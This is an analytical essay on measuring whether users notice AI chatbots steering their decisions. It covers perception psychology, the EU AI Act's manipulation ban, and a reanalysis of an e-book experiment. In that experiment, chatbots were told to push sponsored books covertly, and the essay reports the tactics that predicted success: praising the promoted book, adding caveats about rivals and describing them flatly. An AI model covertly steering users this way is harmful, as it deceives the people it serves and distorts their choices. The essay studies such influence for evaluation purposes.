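# Measuring Whether Users Notice an AI System's Influence on Them

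## What it means to be influenced without noticing

Conversational AI systems recommend products, explain the news and argue for positions, and in doing so they can change what people choose and believe. It is harder to establish whether people notice the change than whether it happened. An experimenter can show that a chatbot changed people's choices by comparing groups of users. Showing that the users did not notice requires finding out what each of them was aware of, usually by asking, and their answers are difficult to use as evidence. Psychologists who study perception have struggled with this problem since the 1880s, mostly using stimuli too faint or too brief to make out clearly. Anyone who tests AI systems for manipulation inherits their methods and disputes.

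Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot to help choose a novel, and the company that runs the chatbot has instructed it to favour one title. The shopper reads all the advice, buys the promoted book, and afterwards tells a researcher that the chatbot didn't push anything. (Researchers have run a similar book-shopping experiment.) A systematic tilt towards one choice or view is called *steering*. The shopper has apparently missed it, but there are at least four things they could have missed.

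One thing a user can fail to notice is the *message*, the words themselves. A reader who skims might miss the line that calls the promoted novel a prize-winner. This shopper read everything, so they didn't miss the message.

A user can also miss the *slant* of those words. Suppose the chatbot gives the promoted novel four admiring sentences and each rival a single flat one, and leaves out a book that would have suited the shopper better. The shopper can easily read all of that without noticing the imbalance, and can't spot the omission without already knowing the other book.

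The *intent* is the purpose behind the slant. A shopper might well notice that the chatbot promotes one novel and assume it does so because the novel is good, without knowing that the company asked for the promotion.

Finally, the shopper may not notice the *effect*, which is the change in their own choice. They may spot the tilt, guess that somebody is paying for it, and still buy the book, sincerely believing they would have chosen it anyway.

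A person can notice a slant in a chatbot's answers, a sales motive behind them or their effect on a decision, and still miss the others. A shopper who says the chatbot pushed nothing could be denying any of the three, so a researcher can conclude very little from the remark alone and would need different evidence to check each denial.

### The masked arrow

The classic laboratory design for studying influence without awareness uses a masked prime. An arrow pointing left or right appears on a screen for a few hundredths of a second. A tangle of lines, called the mask, immediately replaces it so that the viewer can't see it clearly. A second arrow then appears in full view, and the viewer presses a key as quickly as possible to show which way it points. People tend to respond faster when the two arrows agree and slower when they conflict, so the masked arrow evidently affects their responses.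 In a later block of trials, the experimenter shows the same displays and asks which way the masked arrow points. If viewers can only guess, even though the arrow affected their speed, the experimenter has the traditional evidence for perception without awareness. The same design works with words instead of arrows.

The speed of the key press is an *indirect measure* because it shows that something affected behaviour, whether or not the person knew. The question about the masked arrow is a *direct measure* because it tests whether the person was aware of what affected them. When the indirect measure shows an effect and the direct measure shows no awareness, psychologists call this a *dissociation*. In the bookshop, the indirect measure is how much more often shoppers buy the promoted title from a steered chatbot than from a neutral one. The direct measure is whatever the researcher asks them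 about the steering.

A direct measure can be objective or subjective. Asking which way the arrow pointed gives an *objective measure*, because the experimenter knows the right answer. Asking whether the viewer saw anything gives a *subjective measure*, because the viewer is reporting an inner state that the experimenter cannot check. The choice between them can reverse a conclusion. For example, a viewer might report seeing nothing yet name the arrow's direction correctly 65 times in 100, when guessing would yield about 50. A researcher who trusts the subjective measure will call this perception without awareness, while one who trusts the objective measure will conclude that the viewer was at least slightly aware of the arrow and that the report was mistaken or overcautious.

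*New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reviews how the field has gone back and forth between these positions. In 1884, Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had participants compare pressures on a finger and rate their experience on a scale from 0 to 3. Participants who reported no awareness still told the pressures apart better than chance. In 1898, Boris Sidis found that people who saw only a faint blur where there was a letter or digit could also name the character better than chance. Both experiments relied on participants' reports of their experience. In 1960, Charles Eriksen objected that such reports might mostly reflect how much evidence a person wants before claiming to have seen something. Researchers then increasingly required chance performance on an objective test before concluding that someone was unaware.

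That standard proved hard to meet. In Anthony Marcel's 1983 experiments, which seemed to show that people process the meaning of words they cannot see, participants counted as unaware if they scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Two years later, Jim Cheesman and Philip Merikle applied a stricter criterion and could not replicate the result. Some sceptics now propose that conscious perception should be the default explanation, which anyone claiming unconscious perception must rule out. It is also unclear whether the two sorts of direct measure pick out different levels of awareness. In a recent experiment that Jimenez and colleagues describe, Prieto's group collected both measures on every trial and found that they gave comparable values on a common scale.

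### Text in plain view

The masked arrow serves as a model of unnoticed influence because the experimenter can turn its visibility down. Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023), in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, set out the usual picture: every stimulus has some intensity, such as loudness, brightness or duration, and a subliminal one is strong enough to affect behaviour but too weak for the person to be aware of perceiving it. (The vocabulary can mislead here. In that picture the "objective threshold" is the point where a stimulus begins to affect behaviour. Perception researchers more often use the phrase for the point where people's answers about the stimulus fall to chance, and the two need not coincide.)

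Chatbot text has no such dial. The shopper saw every sentence and could scroll up to reread any of them, but may not have noticed the text's slant, the intent behind it or its effect. "Below the threshold" must therefore refer to one of these rather than to the words themselves.

In one respect, Peirce and Jastrow's experiment resembles the chatbot's slant more closely than the masked arrow does. Their participants could feel the pressure on the finger but reported not noticing the difference between one pressure and another. Slant also depends on comparison, because it lies in how warmly the chatbot treats one book relative to the others. A reader can take in each sentence without making that comparison.

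Influence through visible material is common outside chatbots. Bermúdez and colleagues cite a 2014 study of search engines in which merely reordering the same 30 results shifted voting preferences by more than 20%. Participants could read every result, but a large share of them did not notice the intervention. Bermúdez and colleagues also describe messages that Uber sent to drivers who were about to stop for the day, such as one telling the driver that another $6 would bring net earnings to $40. A driver may understand the message and still miss that its arbitrary target makes logging off feel like a loss. A Facebook user who sees an advert matched to their predicted personality knows that it is an advert and what it is for, but has no way of telling that the advertiser chose the wording for extroverts.

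Truly subliminal stimuli have much less influence. Their effects, if they exist, tend to vanish within about a tenth of a second, and the stimuli seem able to trigger only actions that the person already intends. Their weakness is therefore no reason to expect weak effects from chat, and a large effect from a chatbot would not be evidence for subliminal perception.

The two settings differ in other ways that matter for measurement:

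| What the person may miss | Masked arrow | Steered book advice | Can a researcher mark the person's answer right or wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Barely visible, or invisible | In full view | Yes, against the transcript |
| Slant | Nothing beyond the arrow's direction | Spread over several replies, and partly a matter of omission | Yes, if the researcher knows which conversations had the tilt |
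| Intent | The experimenter's, in what participants know to be an experiment | The company's instruction, which appears nowhere in the text | Yes, if an instruction is on record |
| Effect | A faster or slower key press, averaged over many trials | One purchase | Not for a single shopper |

The last row is the hardest to measure. Suppose that 40 in 100 shoppers buy a certain novel from a neutral chatbot and 60 in 100 buy it from a steered one. The steering evidently changed some choices, but nobody, including the shoppers, can tell which of the 60 buyers would have bought something else. If the steering put nobody off the novel and all 60 say that the chatbot made no difference, 40 of them are right. A laboratory can estimate the effect of a masked arrow on one viewer by repeating the trial several hundred times, but a shopper buys the novel only once and cannot go back and choose without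 the advice.

### What European law prohibits

The difference between unseen words and an unseen slant also matters in law. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, forbids anyone to place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that relies on "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or on deceptive or purposefully manipulative methods, if certain other conditions are met. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain these conditions. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken. The resulting behaviour must also cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably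 likely to. A plausible causal link must connect the technique, the distortion and the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy think tank, treats this link as a separate condition and describes the overall threshold as high.

This wording is current. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended Article 5 only to add bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. Point (a) is unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's 2026 review of the prohibitions gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the rules for enforcing them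 apply.

The ban does not cover the shopper with the promoted novel, even if the shopper is completely unaware of the influence, because the price of a paperback is not significant harm. The ban could apply if the chatbot were promoting a fraudulent investment, since the Commission's examples of financial harm include a chatbot that offers fraudulent products.

The meaning of "subliminal" is less clear, since the Act does not define it. Bermúdez and colleagues contrast two definitions. Under the narrow one, a subliminal technique presents a stimulus that the person remains unaware of. Under the broad one, which they defend, the person need only be likely to remain unaware of the influence attempt, of how the influence works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. In the bookshop example, the narrow definition concerns only the message, while the broad one covers intent and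 effect, and its clause about how the influence works comes close to slant. Only the broad definition could apply to ordinary chatbot text.

One worry is that the broad definition of "subliminal" covers nearly all persuasion, since few people could explain how even honest persuasion works on them. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that a "technique" has to produce the unawareness predictably, and that the Act bans only techniques that distort behaviour and do harm. This answers the worry about what the law forbids, but the definition still distinguishes little without those other conditions. They were also writing about an earlier draft, which named only subliminal techniques, so everything objectionable had to fit under that heading. The final text adds manipulative and deceptive techniques, so there is less need to stretch the meaning of "subliminal".

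The Commission nonetheless chose wording very close to the broad definition. Under its guidelines, a subliminal technique must be capable of influencing behaviour while the person remains unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or opinions. Most of the examples are of the narrow kind, such as images shown too briefly to register and speech hidden under other sounds. One that could apply to text is misdirection, where a system draws attention to some content so that the person fails to notice other content. The Commission also writes that the prohibitions should be read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines (up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher). A lawyer could use these guidelines to argue either that a slanted book recommendation uses a subliminal technique or that it does not.

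Unawareness can also matter to the part of the test on material distortion, which concerns informed decisions. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires understanding the relevant information, including the AI system's possible effects on one's own behaviour. A user who doesn't notice the effect may therefore lack that understanding, even if the technique itself was not subliminal.

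Yet proof of unawareness is not strictly necessary. *Recital 29*, the passage of the Act that explains the ban, extends it to techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. Intent is not necessary either. The Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from a training process that rewards them, without anyone wanting it to. A question asking users about intent then has no correct answer to score against, because the system was given no instruction for them to notice.

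Telling users that they are talking to a machine does not ensure that they notice its influence. A label identifies the source of a message but does not reveal its slant, purpose or effect. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that chatbots can harm people through long series of seemingly insignificant conversations, even when users know they are talking to a chatbot, and cites evidence that such labels may deepen trust.

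Under the law, an authority need only show that the distortion is likely, not that it has already happened, based on scientific knowledge and what is known of the system's real-life impact. The usual benchmark is the "average" individual in the group concerned. The Commission borrows this benchmark from consumer law and points out that the consumer-law test is not statistical. A finding that seven in ten users failed to notice the steering would therefore be useful evidence, but the law sets no threshold to compare it with. Bermúdez and colleagues call for "subliminality measures" that could check each clause of their definition separately.

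### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

The EU AI Act covers influence that people notice and cannot resist, so it takes a side in a philosophical dispute over whether manipulation must be hidden. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) describes the hidden-influence view as the most influential in the field. The view is appealing because it explains how manipulation differs from persuasion. Someone who knows that another party is trying to change their mind can weigh the attempt, discount it or walk away, while someone who does not know cannot consent or resist.

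On this view, the hidden part of an influence need not be the words. Cohen (2023) uses the same definition and criticised the draft AI Act for targeting hidden content, arguing that the real power of manipulative AI lies in finding and exploiting individual weaknesses in perception and attention.

Some philosophers, including Michael Klenk, deny that manipulation must be hidden. The standard counterexample is the guilt trip. A father tells his daughter not to worry about him because he will be fine eating alone. She knows he is trying to make her feel guilty, but she cancels her plans anyway. Most people would call that manipulation, even though nothing about it is secret. Similarly, research on nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, suggests that people may respond to a nudge even when they know about it. Klenk proposes that manipulation is marked by carelessness instead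 of secrecy. The manipulator wants the influence to work and does not care whether it gives the other person good reasons.

A defender of the hidden-influence view can answer that the daughter perhaps sees her father's intent but misses how far his remark has changed what she wants to do. Some guilt trips surely work like that, but not all do. A daughter could see the whole thing, including its effect on her, and give in resentfully. The defender then has to call her case pressure instead of manipulation, which makes the dispute largely about a word, since both sides can agree that the father has treated her badly.

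The disagreement has practical consequences for anyone evaluating an AI system. Franklin and colleagues treat covertness as a matter of degree, and as a good proxy for manipulation that sometimes fails. This is a sensible basis for measurement because it lets a researcher study awareness without first settling the definition of manipulation. But the proxy predictably fails when manipulation is open. Evidence that users fully noticed the steering rules out manipulation only if manipulation must be hidden. If Klenk is right that it need not be, a companion chatbot that makes people feel guilty for logging off could be manipulating users who can all describe precisely what it is doing.

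## Showing that the AI changed people's choices

A researcher has to show that an AI influenced people before studying whether they noticed. Researchers usually do this by randomly assigning people to a steered or an unsteered chatbot and comparing their choices. Current systems can produce large effects. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found AI systems more persuasive than world championship debaters, and more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran a real version of the bookshop example with 2,012 e-book readers in the United States, then asked them whether they had noticed any bias.

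### The e-book experiment

Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 popular books and picked one to receive after the study. In the chat versions, the software fetched five books for each request and randomly marked one as sponsored. Because the marking was random, sponsored books were on average no better than the rest, so participants would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time if nobody had promoted them.

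Salvi and colleagues compared five arms, or groups that received different treatment. In the search placement arm, participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. In the chat placement arm, a chatbot showed the sponsored book first but gave every book its neutral catalogue description. In the persuasion arm, the researchers told the same chatbot to push the sponsored book strongly and never mention the sponsorship. In the labelled arm, the chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants received a warning in advance and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. In the concealed arm, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade subtly enough that users would not suspect anything. Each participant in a chat arm talked to one of five randomly assigned models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. Within each arm, the models did not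 differ significantly in how often participants chose sponsored books.

| Arm | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change in keeping after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
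| Labelled | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made participants choose sponsored books only 4.4 points more often, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28 to 41. Participants in the labelled arm chose sponsored books 5.7 points less often than those in the persuasion arm. That difference is not statistically significant, but the interval runs from 15.2 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so a label could protect a fair number of shoppers without this experiment detecting it.

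In the transcripts from the persuasion arm, the chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals, and almost always praised it in superlatives. But the tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice were adding caveats about the rivals and describing them so flatly that a reader had no reason to be interested. The chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this is a correlation, and something else about some conversations may have made both the caveats and a sponsored choice more likely. Even the concealed chatbots wrote 29 more words about sponsored books, although they were instructed to write descriptions of similar length.

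After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then looked at a list of everything they had seen and picked the books they thought were favoured. Salvi and colleagues scored each person by the share of their picks that were sponsored. Someone who picked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. The detection accuracy in the table is the average of these scores.

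That average reflects both how many people reported bias and how accurately they named the promoted books, so it is not the proportion who spotted the promotion. In the persuasion arm, 22.3% of participants reported bias and their average score was 80.1%, which multiply to roughly 17.9%. The result is low mainly because so few people reported bias. Most of those who did knew which books the chatbot had favoured. In the concealed arm, those who reported bias still averaged 68.0%. The score also doesn't penalise participants for sponsored books they failed to name, so someone who correctly named only one of four would get full marks.

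In the two placement arms, where the descriptions were neutral, about one participant in ten reported bias, and these participants mostly named the wrong books. Some of the "yes" answers in the persuasion arms probably arose the same way. The sensitivity measure d' takes this background rate into account.

Participants could also swap their book for $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant difference between any two arms. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, reasoning that people who had merely gone along with the chatbot would have readily taken the cash. But around two thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so many of them cannot have cared much about the book they chose. Such a choice may be far easier to change than a choice of pension or doctor.

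Finally, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The proportion keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion arms. In the plain persuasion arm, 26 people gave up their book for the dollar, about one in six of those who had kept it, while 5 people switched the other way. These changes don't show which people the chatbot had influenced. Some of the 26 might have chosen the same book anyway and given it up out of annoyance, while some shoppers whom the chatbot had persuaded might have kept theirs because they were still glad of it. The proportion also fell by 3.2 points in the chat placement arm, where the chatbot hadn't tried to persuade anyone.

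### What random assignment leaves unknown

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a researcher can attribute the 34.4-point difference between persuasion and chat placement to the persuasion. As in the earlier bookshop example, though, the comparison cannot show which individuals changed their choice. There are four possibilities for each person:

| Kind of participant | Choice in chat placement | Choice under persuasion |
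|---|---|---|
| Would choose a sponsored book anyway | Sponsored | Sponsored |
| Moved | Other | Sponsored |
| Put off | Sponsored | Other |
| Would never choose a sponsored book | Other | Other |

Under persuasion, the sponsored choices come from the "anyway" and "moved" groups, which make up 61.2 in 100 participants. In chat placement, they come from the "anyway" and "put off" groups, which make up 26.8 in 100. The "anyway" group is in both totals, so the difference of 34.4 is the number moved minus the number put off. The number moved is therefore 34.4 plus the number put off, which means persuasion moved at least 34.4 in 100 participants.

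Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the general rule. If *p*₁ is the rate of the outcome with the treatment and *p*₀ the rate without it, then

max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) ≤ share moved ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀).

The limits here are 34.4% and 61.2%. These are the tightest limits possible from the two rates without further assumptions. A larger sample would make the estimates of the limits more precise but would not bring the limits closer together.

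If persuasion put nobody off choosing a sponsored book, it moved exactly 34.4 in 100 people to choose one. Those people would make up about 56% of everyone in the persuasion arm who chose a sponsored book (34.4 divided by 61.2), and the other 44% would have chosen one anyway. Tian and Pearl call the 56% figure the *probability of necessity*, which is the chance that someone who received the treatment and showed the outcome would not have shown it otherwise. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, call it the backward persuasion rate, and distinguish it from a forward rate that concerns only people who would not otherwise have taken the action. The forward rate measures how well the persuasion worked, and in the e-book experiment it would be 47%, since persuasion moved 34.4 of the 73.2 in 100 who would have chosen something else. The backward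 rate is the relevant one for judging a buyer who denies having been influenced.

Both percentages depend on Jun and Lee's no-backlash condition, which is that the message put nobody off choosing a sponsored book. Without that condition, they are only minimums. Some backlash is plausible, since a shopper who dislikes a hard sell may avoid a book the chatbot keeps praising. If the message put off 5 people in 100, it must have persuaded 39.4 in 100, and those people would make up 64% of everyone who chose a sponsored book.

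With no backlash, then, 44% of the people who chose a sponsored book could truthfully say that the persuasion did not bring them to one. A researcher who counted every such denial as a failure of awareness would be wrong about a large minority of them. (Some of that 44% may still have switched from one sponsored book to another, or grown keener on their choice. The published rates record neither.)

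These figures also depend on what the persuasive chat is compared with. Chat placement already put the sponsored book first, so the 34.4 points measure only the effect of adding persuasive wording. With no promotion at all, about 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book. Compared with that, position and wording together changed the choices of at least 41.2 people in 100, or at least 67% of those who chose a sponsored book. A shopper could therefore be right that the wording didn't affect their choice but wrong that the position didn't.

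### Influence that people did not report

Similar reasoning puts limits on how many people the chatbot swayed and who then reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues publish the rates used to calculate these limits, but not the limits themselves.

Suppose again that persuasion put nobody off, so that it moved 34.4 people in 100. In the same arm, 22.3 in 100 reported bias. The number who were moved but reported nothing is then between 12.1 in 100, if everyone who reported bias was moved, and 34.4, if none of them were. Backlash would mean that persuasion had moved more people, so it would not lower the 12.1 but could raise the upper limit to 61.2.

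If the concealed chatbot put nobody off, it moved 13.9 people in 100 (40.7 minus 26.8), while 14.6 in 100 reported bias. Everyone it moved could have reported bias, so the number moved without reporting it lies between 0 and 13.9 in 100. These rates alone therefore don't prove that anyone was moved without reporting bias, even though the researchers designed this arm to escape notice. It is unlikely that everyone who was moved reported bias, because 10.7% reported it even in chat placement, and there is no reason why such people should all be the ones whom the concealed chatbot moved. But ruling it out requires an assumption about who reports bias.

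Salvi and colleagues conclude that in all three persuasion arms the rate of successful influence substantially exceeded the rate of detection. That holds if everyone who chose a sponsored book counts as influenced. Counting only the excess over chat placement gives a different picture:

| Arm | Moved, if nobody was put off (per 100) | Reported bias (per 100) | Moved and reported no bias (per 100) |
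|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 34.4 | 22.3 | 12.1 to 34.4 |
| Labelled | 28.7 | 39.9 | 0 to 28.7 |
| Concealed | 13.9 | 14.6 | 0 to 13.9 |

The plain persuasion arm was the only one in which the chatbot clearly moved more people than the number who reported bias. Using the composite detection score instead of reported bias would restore a gap in the concealed arm, 13.9 against 9.5, but that score is an average mark rather than a count of people.

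A researcher with the individual records could narrow these ranges by counting how many people both reported bias and chose a sponsored book. Anyone who reported bias but chose a different book cannot be among the people moved, because everyone who was moved chose a sponsored book. If half of those who reported bias in the persuasion arm had chosen a different book, at most about 11 in 100 people would have been both moved and willing to report bias, and at least 23 in 100 would have been moved without reporting bias.

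Each arm had only about 400 participants, so the limits are uncertain. The floor of 12.1 combines three estimated rates, and its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 22 even under the least favourable assumption about how choices and reports are correlated. The persuasion arm therefore supports the claim that the chatbot changed the choices of some people who reported no bias, although the number could be small. The data from the concealed arm are consistent with a floor of zero, but also with a floor of several people in 100.

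The arms also come from two studies, one run in January 2026 (search placement, chat placement and persuasion) and one in February (labelled and concealed). Random assignment protects the comparison between persuasion and chat placement, because the researchers assigned both groups from the same pool in the same week. The figure of 13.9 for the concealed arm, however, compares February's participants with January's. The recruitment rules were the same, but any difference between the people who signed up would distort that figure, and even a small difference would matter because the floor is so close to zero.

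### Which answers a researcher can mark

The researchers knew which books the software had marked as sponsored in every conversation, so they could score each participant's answer about slant as right or wrong. The participants also had most of the evidence they needed, because the chatbot described the sponsored book and competing books side by side and they could compare the descriptions.

Nobody could grade in the same way a buyer's answer about whether the AI changed their choice, because neither the buyer nor the researcher knows what the buyer would have chosen in chat placement.

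Psychologists argued over a version of this problem after Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson claimed in 1977 that people have little or no access to the mental processes behind their behaviour, and that their explanations are mostly guesses made afterwards. Smith and Miller replied the following year that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causality in a way that denied participants access to it. The objection is strong when the cause is a difference between two versions and each participant sees only one. Nihm (1984), in *Self-reports on mental processes*, made the point with what looks like a satirical recipe for proving that people lack self-insight. The researcher puts people in a between-subjects design (one in which each person gets only one version), deceives them, and asks them to identify what was manipulated. When they fail, the researcher concludes that they do not understand the causes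 of their own behaviour.

The objection is weaker against the e-book experiment's question about bias, because users could have noticed the slant within a single conversation. It would apply fully to a question about whether the AI had affected them.

A researcher can still show that a group's answers about effect are wrong in total. Suppose only 10 in 100 participants in the persuasion arm had said that the chatbot changed their choice. Persuasion changed the choices of at least 34.4 in 100, so at least 24.4 in 100 would have been wrong to deny it, though the researcher couldn't tell which ones. If 40 in 100 had said that the chatbot changed their choice, the total would look about right, but most of them might still have been people whose choice it hadn't changed.

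### Repeated choices and choices recorded in advance

Repeated choices would let a researcher estimate the AI's effect on one person. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had each participant make 100 choices, either between homes to rent or between films. The options varied on nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to each attribute, then compared these estimates with the weights the person reported. The average correlation between the two sets of weights for an individual was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films.

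People can therefore be quite accurate about what drives their choices, at least when they can see the relevant features listed. About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but accuracy was also high among the rest. Slant is harder to report accurately because chatbots don't list it among a book's attributes.

To apply the method to steering, a researcher could have each shopper make many choices, with the chatbot favouring a randomly selected book in some conversations and none in others. The researcher could then compare the shopper's tendency to follow the slant with the shopper's own account. But one person's choices give a noisy estimate of that tendency. If a shopper picks the sponsored book 27% of the time without persuasion and 61% of the time with it, 20 choices under each condition would measure the difference with a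 standard error of about 15 percentage points. Many shoppers would also have learned to look for the slant by the fortieth conversation. And because the estimate would describe only a tendency, the researcher still could not say whether the chatbot had changed any particular purchase.

Alternatively, a researcher could ask shoppers to choose from neutral descriptions first, then let them talk to the chatbot and choose again. The researcher needs to record the first choice when it is made, because a shopper who has changed their mind may sincerely remember having wanted the promoted book from the start. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked people to recall what they had believed before reading a text, and found that their memories were biased towards what they believed afterwards.

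Some shoppers might switch books even without the chatbot's influence, because people choose inconsistently. In the food-choice experiment in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, participants picked the item they had valued more highly in only 64% of trials. The researcher would therefore need a second group who talk to a neutral chatbot, to measure how often shoppers switch to the sponsored book anyway. If 30 in 100 switch with a steered chatbot and 8 in 100 with a neutral one, the steering caused at least 22 of the 30 switches, but any one of the 30 shoppers might be among the 8 who would have switched regardless. That leaves much less doubt than the 44% in the e-book experiment. The drawback of asking shoppers to choose twice is that they may defend their first choice or wonder why the researcher is asking again.

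Other measurements taken before the treatment can also narrow the limits, as *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) notes. Suppose an initial survey splits shoppers equally between those who usually follow recommendations and those who are wary of them. Persuasion raises the rate of sponsored choices from 20% to 80% among the followers but lowers it from 30% to 20% among the wary. The overall rate rises from 25% to 50%, so without the survey a researcher could conclude only that persuasion led at least 25 in 100 people to choose a sponsored product. With the survey, the researcher can conclude that persuasion led at least 30 in 100 to choose one and deterred at least 5 in 100 from doing so. Salvi and colleagues asked participants about their trust in AI before the shopping task, so their data would allow this kind of analysis.

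## What the awareness question asks, and when it is asked

Most participants in the e-book experiment said they had noticed no bias. How much a researcher can conclude from that depends on how the question was worded and when participants answered it. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) set out four criteria for a good test of awareness: reliability, relevance, immediacy and sensitivity. After reviewing several areas of research, they found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences affect decisions, and they attributed much of the apparent evidence to poor awareness tests.

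A test is *reliable*, in their sense, if the answers depend only on things that also affected the behaviour. Suppose a shopper feels foolish about falling for a chatbot's sales pitch and tells the researcher there wasn't one. The test is unreliable in this case because embarrassment changed the answer but had no effect on the purchase.

An awareness test is *relevant* if its questions are about the information that led to the behaviour. If the chatbot sold a novel by not mentioning a better one, a question about whether it praised the novel too much is irrelevant.

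For *immediacy*, the researcher should ask during the behaviour if asking doesn't change it, and otherwise as soon as possible afterwards. A user surveyed a week after discussing pensions with a chatbot may have forgotten how it compared the funds.

A *sensitive* test gives people the same reminders they had when they acted. A shopper facing a blank survey page can no longer see the book descriptions, and might recognise the slant if the researcher showed them the transcript. (They might also spot a slant that they missed the first time, so the researcher would have to ask what they had noticed during the chat.)

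Newell and Shanks think researchers can meet these criteria by using ordinary questions more carefully. Relevance and immediacy are especially hard to meet with chatbots, because researchers often don't know which part of a conversation persuaded someone, and people can forget parts of a long conversation.

### Matching the question to the influence

In experiments with masked stimuli, researchers can usually say exactly what the awareness question should be about. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, call this the *critical feature*, the difference in the stimulus that produces the indirect effect. They imagine an experiment in which a red or green square or diamond flashes just before a second, clearly visible figure. If viewers have to respond to the visible figure's shape, the hidden figure's shape speeds or slows their responses,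 and its colour has no effect. If they have to respond to colour, only the hidden figure's colour has an effect. The awareness question should therefore be about shape in the first task and colour in the second, even though the displays are the same.

Asking about anything else creates a *mismatch* between the direct and indirect tasks. Even asking whether viewers saw a hidden figure at all would be a mismatch, because the effect depends on the figure's shape or colour, not its presence. The mismatch can change the conclusion. Schmidt and Biafora describe an experiment with masked arrows in which viewers became better at detecting the arrow as the gap between arrow and mask grew, but could still only guess which way it pointed. Researchers would have called these viewers aware if they had asked about detection, but unaware if they had asked about direction, which was what affected the viewers'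 key presses.

Even when the question is the right one, people can also base their answers on something other than what it asks about. *Criterion content*, a term Schmidt and Biafora take from Daniel Kahneman, is the set of cues a person uses to answer. For example, someone asked whether a hidden figure was a square or a diamond might watch one spot on the screen and answer "square" whenever it flickers. They could score well this way without ever seeing a shape.

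A user asked whether a chatbot was biased can draw on many cues, including how pushy it sounded, whether they agree with it and what they already think of AI companies. Someone who distrusts all chatbots will correctly call a steered one biased without having noticed anything. Another user may notice that the chatbot gave a rival novel one dull sentence, but still answer no because they think of bias as gushing praise.

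Mistakes of the latter kind could be common in the bookshop, because flat descriptions of rivals were among the tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice in the e-book experiment. If those descriptions persuaded users, "was the AI biased?" is a poor question. It would be better to ask users which books the chatbot described least warmly and check their answers against the transcript.

But that correlation doesn't identify the critical feature, which can be hard to find even in a laboratory. Researchers who briefly show people smiling and frowning cartoon faces usually assume that the faces' emotion affects the later response. Schmidt and Biafora cite work suggesting that simpler visual features are responsible, in which case a question about emotion is about the wrong feature. With a chatbot, a researcher could randomly assign users to versions that use different tactics. One version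 might praise the promoted novel lavishly and describe its rivals fairly, while another describes the promoted novel plainly and makes the rivals sound dull. If only the dull descriptions raise the promoted novel's sales, the awareness question should be about those descriptions.

A specific question can distort answers because it reveals what to look for. A shopper who has never thought about the rivals' descriptions may decide, once asked, that they did seem a bit short. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking an open question before the specific one, and by also asking users of an unsteered chatbot both questions.

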